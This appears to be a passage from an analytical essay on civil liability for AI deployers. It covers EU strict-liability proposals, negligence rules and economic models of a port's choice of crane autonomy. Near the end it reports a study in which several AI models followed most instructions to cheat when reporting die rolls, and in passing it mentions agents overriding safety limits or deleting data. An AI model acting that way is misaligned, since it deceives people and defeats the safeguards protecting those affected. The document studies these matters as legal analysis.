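Ramakrishnan defends a modified form of negligence as the foundation of AI liability. He points out that courts have generally refused to impose strict liability on those who sell dangerous things, as opposed to those who use them. This protects developers far more than deployers. He also expects dangerous AI capabilities to spread until they are too common to count as abnormal. Each competitor that copies a deployer's risky practice would then bring all of them closer to escaping strict liability for it.

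His broader objection is that strict liability may lead companies to withhold useful products, because they must pay for all the harm they do but cannot charge for all the good. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would address this by subsidizing the benefits. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could target the subsidies well enough. The objection is stronger for a general model with millions of uses than for a crane, because the port and its customers get most of the crane's benefit and can pay for its accidents.

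Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule instead of strict liability. If an AI model behaves in a clearly flawed way, the injured person could take the case to a jury without any other evidence of carelessness. He suggests that a malfunction could be an act that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it, or a violation of a clear expectation about safety. In a stronger version, the defendant would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care. This is close to the forum post's proposal of liability for fault with the burden of proof reversed.

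English law has had a similar principle since an 1865 case in which six bags of sugar fell from a crane onto a customs officer passing a warehouse in London's docks. The judges held that an accident can itself be evidence of negligence if the defendant managed the equipment and such accidents do not normally happen when people take proper care. The dock worker's family could make almost the same argument about the container.

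The port would reply that it took proper care and that AI agents sometimes fail anyway. If the jury believed this, the family would lose under a malfunction rule. The main difference under strict liability is that proper care would be no defence. The family might do better against the developer, because a flaw in the agent's behaviour is usually better evidence against the company that trained and tested it than against the one that bought it.

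The rule also works better when the AI has plainly malfunctioned, as when a taxi drives through a red light or an agent raises a reactor's safety limit to finish a batch on time. A robot that shoots a teenager holding a toy gun in the dark is a harder case, because a human guard might have made the same mistake. Ramakrishnan would not presume fault from every plausible error, such as a reasonable but wrong medical diagnosis. That makes sense for a chatbot that advises doctors, but it would leave the teenager's family to prove carelessness in the case where the argument for strict liability is strongest.

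A legislature could avoid these difficulties by naming the activities itself. Ramakrishnan accepts that it has this power but doubts that anyone could draw a clear line between dangerous and ordinary AI capabilities. Finding weaknesses in software, for example, can help an attacker or a defender. Physical tasks are easier to list, because carrying a gun or controlling a tank of toxic gas is dangerous in much the same way whatever software is used. In 2020, the European Parliament proposed a list of high-risk AI systems that would be subject to strict liability.

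## Europe's abandoned plan for strict liability of AI operators

The European Parliament's 2020 plan, which included a list of high-risk systems, is the most detailed yet for making deployers pay for harm even when they are not at fault. It would have applied throughout the European Union (EU), required insurance and limited damages. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, replaced it with a milder proposal in 2022, then withdrew that proposal in 2025. The EU has tightened the rules for companies that make AI products, but deployers' liability still depends mainly on the ordinary law of each member state.

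### Heavy machines in public places

The plan grew out of a report by independent experts appointed by the Commission. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, recommended strict liability for operators of technology that can typically cause significant harm, such as AI-driven robots in public spaces. The group argued that people hurt by similar dangers should have similar rights, so if a delivery robot can injure a pedestrian as a car can, it should come under a similar rule. The group did not think a technology's novelty was enough to justify strict liability.

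They had in mind objects "of a certain minimum weight, moved at a certain minimum speed". This is much easier to apply than the American test for abnormally dangerous activities, because a robot's weight and speed can be measured. But Bertolini and Episcopo (2021) criticised the report's division between high-risk and low-risk technology as a source of legal uncertainty.

The experts doubted that strict liability suited industrial robots that stay in a confined area, where few people are at risk and workers' compensation covers the staff. But if a factory's robot malfunctions, leaves the building and hits a passer-by, they thought the factory should pay without proof that anyone there was careless. A visitor hit inside the building falls somewhere between these cases.

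Where strict liability did not apply, the experts wanted deployers to be liable for a machine as they would be for a human assistant doing the same work. A hospital would pay if its surgical robot malfunctioned in a way nobody could have foreseen. Courts would judge the robot by human standards until such machines outperformed people, and by the standard of comparable machines after that.

They also dealt well with deployers who keep no records. If a log was missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to it, the court would presume that the log would have proved the victim's point. The port could no longer improve its legal position by not recording what its crane did.

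### What Parliament asked for

The European Parliament cannot introduce EU legislation itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) made such a request that October and included a complete draft regulation. Parliament adopted the request by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member who led the work, wanted deployers to pay "much like the owner of a car or a dangerous animal", according to the EPP Group's *Strict liability rules for high risk AI systems*.

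The draft regulation applied to two kinds of operator. A frontend operator benefits from the system's operation and has some control over its risk, as a warehouse company does when it runs a robot. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support, as a software company might do from another country. The expert group had proposed strict liability for whichever operator had more control. Parliament's draft instead made each operator liable for the full amount, and let the one that paid recover a share from the other based on how much control each had. This would be better for victims, who would not have to find out who controlled what before suing. However, a backend operator that was also the product's maker would normally come under product liability law instead.

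Strict liability depended on a list of high-risk systems. Parliament defined high risk as a significant potential to cause harm in a way that is random and "goes beyond what can reasonably be expected", and the degree of autonomy was one of the factors. A draft that Voss had presented to the European Parliament (2020) in May listed five types of system:

- drones
- vehicles at automation Levels 4 and 5
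- autonomous traffic management systems
- autonomous robots
- autonomous cleaning machines for public places

The version Parliament adopted left the list blank. That probably made it easier to vote for, since nobody had to agree on which businesses would be strictly liable.

An operator of a listed system could not escape liability by proving it had been careful or arguing the system had acted autonomously. Its main defence was *force majeure*, although it would pay less if the victim was partly to blame and nothing if solely the victim was. California's AB 316 rules out only the autonomy argument.

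Frontend operators of listed systems would have needed liability insurance, as car owners do. Parliament accepted that insurers had little data on AI accidents and might charge too much. It wanted the Commission to work with insurers on affordable policies, and it opposed a publicly funded EU scheme to fill gaps in coverage.

The plan capped damages at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or certain economic losses, down from €10 million and €2 million in Voss's draft. If one accident hurt several people and their claims exceeded the cap, the plan reduced each payment in proportion. Ten people badly injured by a falling drone might therefore get an average of €200,000. Injury compensation covered medical costs and lost earnings, with no separate sum for pain. A cap makes accidents easier to insure against, but this one would have left the worst-injured victims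 to bear much of their own loss. The Florida jury in the Tesla case valued Dillon Angulo's injuries alone at $70 million.

### Systems that were not on the list

For everything else, Parliament kept liability based on fault but reversed the burden of proof. The operator would pay unless it proved that it had chosen a suitable system for the task, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed every available update. It would also pay for harm caused by a hacker who could not be traced or had no money. This settles who should compensate the victims of a hijacked agent, which attribution rules leave open.

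In its resolution, Parliament said that a system the Commission had not yet assessed should come under strict liability if it had caused repeated incidents with serious harm. This resembles the common law rule for dogs known to be dangerous. Parliament's draft articles do not include this provision, so it is unclear how a court would have applied it.

### Easier proof instead of strict liability

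The European Commission responded in September 2022 with *Adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence (AI Liability Directive)*. It left out both strict liability and compulsory insurance, which the Commission said it would reconsider later. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but the directive would have helped them in two ways.

A court could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system if the victim had a plausible claim. If the company refused, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care unless it proved otherwise.

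The directive would also have made causation easier to prove. A victim of an AI accident normally has to show that the defendant was careless, that this carelessness affected what the AI did, and that what the AI did caused the injury. The second point is often the hardest to prove, because nobody can fully explain the AI's behaviour. Under the directive, the court could presume the second point if the victim proved the other two and the carelessness was likely to have influenced the AI. The defendant could then try to disprove it. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would apply only if the court found the second point excessively difficult to prove.

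The Commission gave two main reasons for not proposing strict liability: national legal traditions differed, and the products most likely to justify it were "not yet widely available on the market". The second reason fairly described driverless vehicles in Europe in 2022, but it is a weak reason for delay. A strict liability rule costs operators very little while the machines are rare, and people hurt by the first machines need compensation as much as later victims do.

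The Commission's consultation received 233 responses. Consumer organisations, members of the public and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most businesses thought strict liability disproportionate and opposed shifting the whole burden of proof to defendants. Small and medium-sized companies were more willing to accept making claims easier to prove.

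Businesses also stood to gain from a common rule. Among European companies that planned to use AI but had not started, 43% named liability as an obstacle, more than any other external obstacle. The Commission estimated that its directive would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025, mostly by making liability more predictable. These figures weaken the argument that any new liability rule would discourage the use of AI, though they do not show that companies wanted strict liability.

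### How the directive failed

In July 2024 the Commission sent Parliament and the member states an updated text that put more responsibility on companies deploying AI. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that Voss was concerned about overlap with the EU's new product liability rules but thought they left enough "loopholes" to justify a separate directive. But Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

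Voss pressed on with the directive, and in January 2025 he published a timetable for adopting it by February 2026. A six-week consultation opened on 3 February 2025. Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025) reports that eight days later the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October.

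The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised Europe's AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but says the proposal's prospects were already poor. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* notes that the technology industry had also been pressing for simpler rules.

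Critics called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake", while industry figures quoted in ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* said it could "clean up the patchwork of AI regulation". The industry's argument is unconvincing for liability, because without a common rule, a company that runs robots across the EU has to deal with 27 national systems. Reducing that patchwork was one of the directive's main purposes.

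### What the EU did enact

The Commission had proposed the AI Liability Directive together with a revision of the EU's 1985 law on defective products, and the revision became law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product. A software maker is liable without fault if a defect injures someone, unless the software is free and open-source and was supplied outside any commercial activity. Makers also remain responsible for defects caused by updates they control or by their failure to supply updates needed for safety.

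The victim still has to prove that the product was defective, but a court must presume a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the law requires it to disclose;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

The rule on obvious malfunctions is close to the one Ramakrishnan proposes for AI models. A court must also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or the link is likely. The maker can rebut all these presumptions.

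The directive sets no cap on compensation, and a maker cannot reduce what it owes a victim because someone else was also careless. A carmaker in Tesla's position in the Florida case would therefore owe the victims full compensation, not just its own share, and would have to try to recover some of it from the driver.

Makers are not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control. This defence could be important for AI agents. The expert group wanted to deny it to makers who could predict that their product would develop in unforeseen ways. The directive keeps the defence but lets member states exclude it in some circumstances.

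Member states must put these rules into national law by 9 December 2026. The rules cover products first sold or put into use after 8 December, and the 1985 directive still applies to older ones. An EU directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so a victim in a country that misses the deadline would have to rely mainly on existing national law.

### A robot in the loading bay

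Suppose a warehouse company in the EU buys a robot that carries pallets. At first, the robot stops at the edge of the loading bay and waits for an employee to approve each crossing. To save time, the company then lets it cross without approval. A week later the robot hits a visiting electrician and breaks her hip, and nobody can explain why it did not stop.

Under Parliament's draft, the result depends on the missing list. Voss's version listed "autonomous robots", but only in a sector called "assistance", which may not cover warehouses. If the robot was on the list, the company or its insurer would pay up to €2 million. If not, the company would have to prove that it had taken care, which would be difficult if it had stopped requiring the employee's approval without testing the robot around visitors.

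Under the Commission's proposal, the electrician would have to prove that removing the approval step was careless. The presumption of causation would help her little, because it is fairly obvious that an employee watching the bay might have seen her. It would help much more if the company's mistake were a missed software update. If the robot counted as high-risk, the court could also order the company to hand over its records.

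Under the current rules, her best claim is probably against the maker, if the robot is new enough for the revised directive to apply. A robot that drives into a person in plain view has arguably malfunctioned in an obvious way. The maker might reply that the company's change made the robot dangerous. That defence would be weak if the maker had supplied the setting, since it should have foreseen that customers would use it.

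It would be a better defence if the company had overridden a safety limit. The directive treats anyone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, but only if they then supply it to others or "put it into service", which the directive defines as the first use of a product not previously on the market. A company that modifies its own robot and keeps using it might therefore not count as a manufacturer, and courts will have to settle the point.

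| Rule | Does the warehouse company pay? | Does the maker pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 draft, robot listed | Yes, up to €2 million | Yes, if she proves a defect |
| 2020 draft, robot not listed | Yes, unless it proves that it took care | Yes, if she proves a defect |
| 2022 proposal | Yes, if she proves that it was careless | Much as under current law, through the accompanying proposal on products |
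| Current law, company used the maker's setting | Yes, if she proves that it was careless | Probably, because a court may presume a defect |
| Current law, company overrode a safety limit | Probably, because overriding the limit was careless | Probably not, if the robot was safe as sold |

Getting evidence is also difficult under current law. The revised directive makes defendants disclose the evidence they hold, but if the electrician sues only the maker, the company is not a defendant. The log that shows when the company changed the permissions may be on its computers, and she would have to rely on national court rules to get it. The 2022 proposal would have let a court order the user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence even if the victim was suing someone else.

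National law may also protect victims better than the table suggests. German law already holds a vehicle's keeper liable without fault, and French law makes the keeper of almost any object liable for the damage it does. The abandoned plan would have made the most difference in countries without such broad rules, and for machines other than road vehicles.

If the company tested the change sensibly and the maker proves that the robot was not defective, the electrician would probably get nothing in a country that requires fault. The 2022 proposal would not have helped her. Under Parliament's draft, the company would still have had to pay if its list of high-risk systems had included warehouse robots.

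## How liability changes the autonomy that deployers grant

The warehouse company stopped requiring approval for its robot's trips across the loading bay because approval took time. Liability law decides who pays for the electrician's broken hip, but it may also influence whether a company drops the approval step. A company that expects to pay for every injury has a financial reason to keep an employee watching the robot. One that expects to pay only for injuries caused by its own carelessness will want to know whether a court would consider dropping the step careless.

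### How carefully and how much

Economists distinguish between a person's level of care, meaning how carefully they do something, and their activity level, meaning how much of it they do. Both affect how many accidents the person causes. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, explained why the distinction matters when choosing a liability rule. Under negligence, a careful driver pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so the driver can ignore them when deciding how far to drive, and may go out on a whim even though every mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Under strict liability, the driver pays for all accidents, so a trip is worth taking only if its value to the driver exceeds the expected harm.

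Businesses pass the cost of liability on through their prices. If taxi drivers have to pay for every accident, they add the expected cost to their fares, some passengers stay at home, and taxis hit fewer people. Under negligence, careful drivers aren't liable for accidents, so they leave that cost out. Fares are then too low, and people take too many taxis.

Shavell assumes that lawsuits cost nothing and that courts always recognise proper care. In the simplest version, he also assumes that victims can do nothing to prevent an accident. When pedestrians can choose how much to walk, no rule based on care and harm gives both drivers and pedestrians the right incentives, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. Strict liability is then the better rule if reducing driving matters more than reducing walking. It is the clear choice for the port crane, because dock workers have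 to enter the yard to do their jobs and the port decides how the crane runs.

In theory, wages could give employers some of the same incentive to prevent accidents that liability does. Employees who know how dangerous a job is will take it only if the pay makes up for the danger, so their employer bears the cost of accidents even without a court order. But dock workers are unlikely to know how often a new AI agent makes mistakes, and the port pays no wages to visiting lorry drivers.

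An activity-level argument also raises doubts about the American rule that exempts common activities from strict liability. Shavell (2018) rejects this rule in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*.

Granting autonomy can count as either activity or care. A thousand extra unapproved lifts look like more activity, but removing the person who approved lifts looks like less care. Ramakrishnan argues that many risky decisions fit both descriptions. He accepts that few judges would let a jury find a driver negligent for taking a longer, prettier route to the shops, but he doubts that they would be as tolerant of a company that released an AI system knowing it could not make the system safe. He also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers argued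 instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

### One crane with three settings

In a simple model, the autonomy the port grants its crane agent depends heavily on what the court examines. The port can run the crane in three ways. With human approval, a technician checks each lift before it starts. With monitoring, the agent works by itself while the technician watches and can stop it. With full autonomy, nobody watches. Less supervision saves money but makes a £50 million accident more likely.

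| Setting | Port's yearly gain | Yearly chance of an accident | Expected harm | Gain minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | £0 | 2% | £1 million | −£1 million |
| Monitoring | £3 million | 4% | £2 million | £1 million |
| Full autonomy | £5 million | 10% | £5 million | £0 |

The expected harm is the chance of an accident multiplied by £50 million. The gains are savings compared with human approval, so the negative figure does not mean that the port should scrap the crane. Monitoring is the best setting for the port and its potential victims combined. Moving from approval to monitoring saves £3 million and adds £1 million of expected harm. Moving from there to full autonomy saves another £2 million but adds £3 million of expected harm.

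The next table gives the port's average yearly result, in millions of pounds, after any damages. The figures assume that the port cares only about money and always runs its chosen setting carefully.

| Rule | Approval | Monitoring | Full autonomy | Port's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | −1 | 1 | 0 | Monitoring |
| Negligence, if the court never questions the setting | 0 | 3 | 5 | Full autonomy |
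| Negligence, if the court questions the setting | 0 | 3 | 0 | Monitoring |
| Liability only for known dangers | −0.8 | 2 | 4.5 | Full autonomy |
| Strict liability, if the port has only £2 million to lose | −0.04 | 2.92 | 4.8 | Full autonomy |

Under strict liability the port bears all the harm, so the best setting for everyone is also the best for the port.

Under negligence, a court might check only that the port maintained the sensors and installed the updates. A port that did both would pay nothing after an accident and would choose full autonomy, much as Shavell's careful driver drives too much. But a court could also ask whether a careful port would have left the crane unwatched. On these figures it should find that a careful port would not have, because full autonomy saved the port £2 million but created £3 million of extra harm. The port would then pay for accidents under full autonomy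 but not under monitoring. It would still prefer monitoring if it had to pay only for the three in five accidents that monitoring would have prevented.

Negligence can therefore work as well as strict liability, but only if judges ask about the setting and can estimate the risks fairly well. Under strict liability, the port estimates the risks instead, and it usually knows more about its crane than a judge does.

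Under the rule in the fourth row, the port pays only if someone in charge knew of the danger or had a clear warning. Technicians who approve every lift see most of the near misses, but those on an unwatched crane may go unseen. One assumption in the model is that victims can prove knowledge in 80% of accidents under approval, 50% under monitoring and 10% under full autonomy. The port's expected payments are then £0.8 million, £1 million and £0.5 million respectively, so it pays the least in damages under full autonomy, even though full autonomy causes the most harm.

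This example illustrates the main criticism of the Čelebići test with numbers. The percentages are invented, but the result does not depend on their exact values. With the other figures unchanged, the port would choose full autonomy unless victims could prove knowledge in more than 60% of the accidents it caused. A rule that treats a missing log as proof against the port, like the one the European expert group proposed, might raise the share above that level. Superior responsibility leads to prison rather than damages, but a manager who wants to avoid conviction has the same incentive not to know.

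### A port with little to lose

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it owes. A port with £2 million loses £2 million in an accident that does £50 million of harm, and the victims bear the rest. Its expected payment under full autonomy is only £200,000 a year, far too little to make it watch the crane. A rich company can put itself in this position by giving its cranes to a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. A cap on damages has a similar effect. The European Parliament's proposed limit of €2 million for deaths and injuries would have left even a rich operator with little reason to prevent a much larger disaster.

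Ramakrishnan argues that negligence deters harm better than strict liability when the damage would exceed what a company can pay. In his example, an AI developer with less than a trillion dollars can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but a disaster would cause $5 trillion of damage under the more profitable release and $1 trillion under the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no reason to give up the extra profit. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful, and so save it from bankruptcy.

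The crane figures partly support this. Under strict liability, the port monitors only if it has more than about £33 million to lose. Under negligence, £20 million is enough, provided the court questions the setting, because the port can escape liability completely by monitoring. Below £20 million neither rule leads the port to monitor, so negligence would not change the choice of a port with £2 million.

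Ramakrishnan also writes that once a company has caused more harm than it can pay for, it may have an incentive to take further risks while it waits for the judgment. Another disaster could hardly make its position worse, and a large profit might save it. A port awaiting trial over a fatal accident might therefore switch its other cranes to full autonomy to raise money.

Compulsory insurance can restore the missing incentive if the premium depends on the setting. If the insurer charged exactly the expected harm, the premiums would be £1 million, £2 million and £5 million, and even the port that has only £2 million would choose monitoring. A flat premium of £2 million would not work, because the port would pay the same whether or not anyone watched the crane. A policy that paid out at most £10 million would not work either.

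*Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, with premiums that depend on safety standards. Car insurers already give discounts to careful drivers. Several of its authors work for an insurance group that could benefit, but the crane model supports the same conclusion. The paper also warns that many AI products rely on the same few models, so a single fault could cause accidents in many places at once and leave an insurer with more claims than it had planned for. It adds that some catastrophes may be too large to insure, and recommends expanding punitive damages for these. A crane is easier to insure because its reach and the weight of its load limit the harm it can do.

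Insurers would also need to check which setting the port uses, because a port could pay the premium for monitored operation, then send the technician home and get the savings of full autonomy. Criminal law is useful here because it can punish people whose companies have no money. A director convicted of neglect under British health and safety law can go to prison even if the company is bankrupt.

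### When other people benefit

Strict liability can also make a deployer too cautious. If full autonomy unloads ships faster, lorry drivers spend less time queuing and people who live near the port breathe less exhaust. Suppose these benefits are worth £2 million a year and the port cannot charge for them. Full autonomy is then the best setting overall, because its total benefit of £7 million exceeds the expected harm by £2 million, while the margin for monitoring is £1 million. But the port's own net gain from each setting has not changed, so under strict liability it still chooses monitoring.

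This is Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability for AI developers. A court deciding a negligence case can count the benefit to outsiders. Full autonomy would add £4 million of benefits and £3 million of harm, so a court with these figures should not call it careless. Under strict liability, a government could get the same result with a subsidy like those Weil proposes, paying the port a little over £1 million a year to choose full autonomy.

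Relying on the court instead has two problems. The court would hear about the benefits mostly from the port, which has an incentive to exaggerate them. A negligence rule would also leave the people hurt in an accident without compensation, while the port kept its £5 million and the lorry drivers got home earlier. Strict liability with a subsidy would compensate the victims and still allow full autonomy.

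### Reasons not to investigate

If a deployer is liable only when victims can prove that the deployer knew of a danger, it can also save money by finding out less. Suppose the port monitors its crane and keeps a log of near misses, which lets victims prove knowledge in half of all accidents. Without the log, nobody would notice patterns in the near misses, so the chance of an accident would rise from 4% to 5%, but victims could prove knowledge in only 10% of accidents. Expected harm would rise from £2 million to £2.5 million a year, while the port's expected payments would fall from £1 million to £250,000.

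Ramakrishnan thinks every form of liability discourages investigation to some extent. A company that tests its product can use the tests to show it took care. But the same tests may help victims prove that the product caused their injuries and that the company knew it might, which can lead to punitive damages. Regulators can often require testing and disclosure from makers of other dangerous products. AI developers have faced much less regulation, although they know more about their systems than anyone else.

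Strict liability would remove part of this problem in the crane example, because the port would pay for every accident and would lose £500,000 a year by scrapping the log. Ramakrishnan calls it only a partial cure, because evidence of bad conduct would still increase what juries award and evidence about causation would become more damaging to the company. In his example, a developer can either let anyone download a model or offer it through its own servers, which record how people use it. Allowing downloads is riskier, but after a cyberattack the victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. This gives the developer a reason to choose the riskier release under either strict liability or negligence, though under negligence it might also have to explain to a jury why it took the extra risk.

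This argument is less convincing for most machines with dangerous physical control. When a crane drops a container on someone, the cause of the injury is clear. Causation would be harder to prove if an AI agent at a chemical plant released small amounts of a toxic gas for years and the neighbours slowly became ill. The plant's operator might then prefer not to measure the gas, even under strict liability.

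An advantage of negligence over liability without fault is that it brings out more information after an accident. Victims who have to prove carelessness have more reason to search through a company's decisions, and they publish what they find. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that such lawsuits have helped to start car recalls.

He suggests several laws that could give developers a financial reason to investigate. A court could award extra damages against a developer that failed to discover or disclose a harmful incident, or that had not hired independent experts to look for risks. After certain catastrophes, directors could be personally liable if the company had hired no such experts, or had left out a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the disaster. But he doubts this would be enough, and wants developers to have a legal duty to investigate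 before anyone is hurt, and outsiders to check that they do. For the port, the equivalent would be a duty to keep the log and let an inspector read it.

### Economic models of robot accidents

The crane model assumes that one company makes every decision, but in practice the manufacturer and the deployer both affect the risk. *Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes a rule for dividing the cost of accidents. Under this rule, a careless operator or victim bears the loss, and the manufacturer pays for accidents that happen even though both were careful.

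In the model, the expected cost of accidents is (wz/r) × p × L, where *w* is how much the operator uses the robot, *z* is how much potential victims engage in activities that expose them to it, and *r* is how much the manufacturer spends on research. The probability *p* falls as operators and victims take more care, and *L* is the loss from an accident. Doubling the use of the robot doubles the expected cost, and doubling research spending halves it.

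Guerra and colleagues find that their rule gives operators the right incentive to be careful and manufacturers the right incentive to do research. But operators use robots too much, because they never pay for an accident if they were careful. To correct this, the manufacturer in the model records how much each operator uses the robot and charges (z/r) × p × L for each unit of use, which equals the expected harm from that extra use. A carmaker could charge by the mile, for example, and the maker of a surgical robot by the operation.

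The maker would have to charge the port more for unsupervised lifts, as a good insurer would, because with a flat charge per lift the port would pay the same whether or not anyone was watching. Guerra and colleagues exclude fully autonomous robots from the model on the grounds that operators have no control over them, which would make the operators' incentives irrelevant. This leaves out the deployer's most important decision, which is whether to stop supervising the robot. The port controls that decision, though it may have no control over a fully autonomous crane once it is running.

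The proposal would also give manufacturers a reason to build machines that record what the operator does, since they would have to pay unless the operator was careless. These records would help victims only if they could get them, and Tesla's conduct in the Florida case shows why courts may have to order manufacturers to hand them over.

Other models allow for inattentive supervisors. In *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024), the manufacturer decides how many situations the system can handle alone, and an inattentive user has to handle the rest. Inattention could easily change the best setting for the crane. The 4% accident rate under monitoring assumes that the technician watches the screen. If the technician watches television instead, as Uber's backup driver did, and the rate rises above 6%, monitoring becomes worse than full autonomy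 because it prevents too few accidents to justify its cost.

Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, find that a user who acts on an AI's predictions should bear all the liability if the user judges the AI's accuracy correctly. If the user overestimates it, moving some of the liability to the manufacturer can improve the outcome. This supports dividing responsibility in cases like McGee's, where the driver relied on Autopilot to avoid crashes. But all these results follow from assumptions about how people respond to costs, and do not show how real deployers behave.

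### What experiments have measured

A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that varied deployers' liability and measured how much autonomy they granted. A direct test would give managers the same machine and the same possible profits, randomly assign them to different liability rules, and record how much they let the machine do alone. The closest experiments examine how people assign blame and how they behave when a machine acts for them.

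Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup, each of which could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more.

People blamed a machine driver less when it had a human backup. In a study of 786 people, a machine that was the main driver scored 57.2 out of 100 for blame and responsibility if its backup was human, and 68 if its backup was another machine, although it behaved the same way in both cases. In a second study, of 382 people, a machine driving alone scored 75.6, compared with 59.5 when it had a human backup. The size of the effect is uncertain, because humans scored about 17 points more than machines in these two studies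 but only 2.6 points more in the largest study, which had 2,000 participants.

A company that wants to avoid blame may therefore keep a person alongside the machine even if that person can prevent few accidents, creating what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. This protects a carmaker more than it protects the port. A carmaker may pay less if jurors blame the car's owner, but the port still has to pay if they blame its technician, because it employs the technician, although it may escape prosecution.

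Something similar can happen when there is no human backup. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases about generative AI, such as a voice-cloning scam and an AI that deleted a business's data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the blame in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again.

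If jurors regarded the AI as the company's responsibility, the company's share should have grown by the AI's full share once the AI was removed. In 71 of 97 responses, part of the AI's share went to the user or the victim. Much of this came from increasing everyone's share in proportion, but in 26 of 95 responses the user or victim received more than that would explain. One juror first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user, so the company's share fell by 10 percentage points.

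This suggests that an AI's apparent independence can protect the company offering it, at least with some jurors. The port might not benefit, because a business that buys an agent and gives it instructions resembles the user in these cases as much as it resembles the company. Nguyen and colleagues also varied the legal rules jurors saw but not what a deployer had to pay, and none of their cases involved a machine that could crush someone.

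The best evidence on delegation itself concerns dishonesty. In Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, participants rolled a die ten times and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could make money by lying. In the first study, of 597 people, some reported their own rolls and others had a machine do it. The more vaguely they could instruct the machine, the less honest they were:

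| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% |
| By giving the machine exact rules | About 75% |
| By choosing examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a goal between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

To cheat, a participant who gave the machine exact rules had to tell it to report a one as a six. A participant who gave it a goal could turn a dial towards profit and let the machine misreport the rolls. A port manager who tells an agent to move as many containers as possible similarly never has to tell it to ignore the people in the yard. A liability rule that depends on what the manager knew or ordered would make such vague instructions even more attractive.

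The experiment does not show that people delegate in order to get this protection. In the second study, 801 participants could choose whether to use the machine. Köbis and colleagues expected more of them to choose it when the instructions were vague, but about half did so in every version. The stakes were also a few cents, and there was no accident or legal liability.

A later study compared machines with human agents who received written instructions. Participants were no more likely to ask a machine to cheat than a person, but the machines were far more obedient. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each followed 98% of instructions to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 followed 79%. Many of the humans refused, even though obeying would have earned them more. Explicit prohibitions reduced the machines' cheating but usually did not eliminate it. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer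 ones may behave differently. Still, a port that replaces a crane driver with an AI agent may lose a safeguard, because a driver can refuse an order that would endanger people.

### Carmakers that accept the risk

Carmakers have made choices about autonomy that affect their liability. A carmaker can blame the driver for failing to supervise a Level 2 system, but that argument is much weaker at Level 3. Weil and colleagues expect liability for crashes to move from drivers to manufacturers as cars do more of the driving.

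When Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, in Germany in 2022, it said it would accept responsibility for crashes the system caused while in control. The system worked only on motorways, in heavy traffic and at up to 60 km/h. Tesla left supervision to its customers, and it let George McGee use Autopilot's steering on a type of road that its manual ruled out. The crane model predicts this pattern, because a company that pays for accidents restricts its machine more than one that can pass much of the cost to someone else.

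But there are other explanations. International rules at first limited this type of Level 3 system to 60 km/h, so Mercedes could not have offered a faster one regardless of who was liable. High costs led Mercedes and BMW to drop their Level 3 systems. Those costs may have included the expected cost of accidents, but nobody outside the companies knows how much it mattered. A system that works only in slow motorway traffic is also hard to sell at a high price.

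Staying at Level 2 lets a carmaker sell more automation while its customers remain responsible for watching the road. The Benavides verdict reduced that advantage. If the verdict is upheld on appeal, carmakers will have a stronger reason to lock inattentive drivers out of the system, or to move to a level that doesn't require drivers to watch the road.

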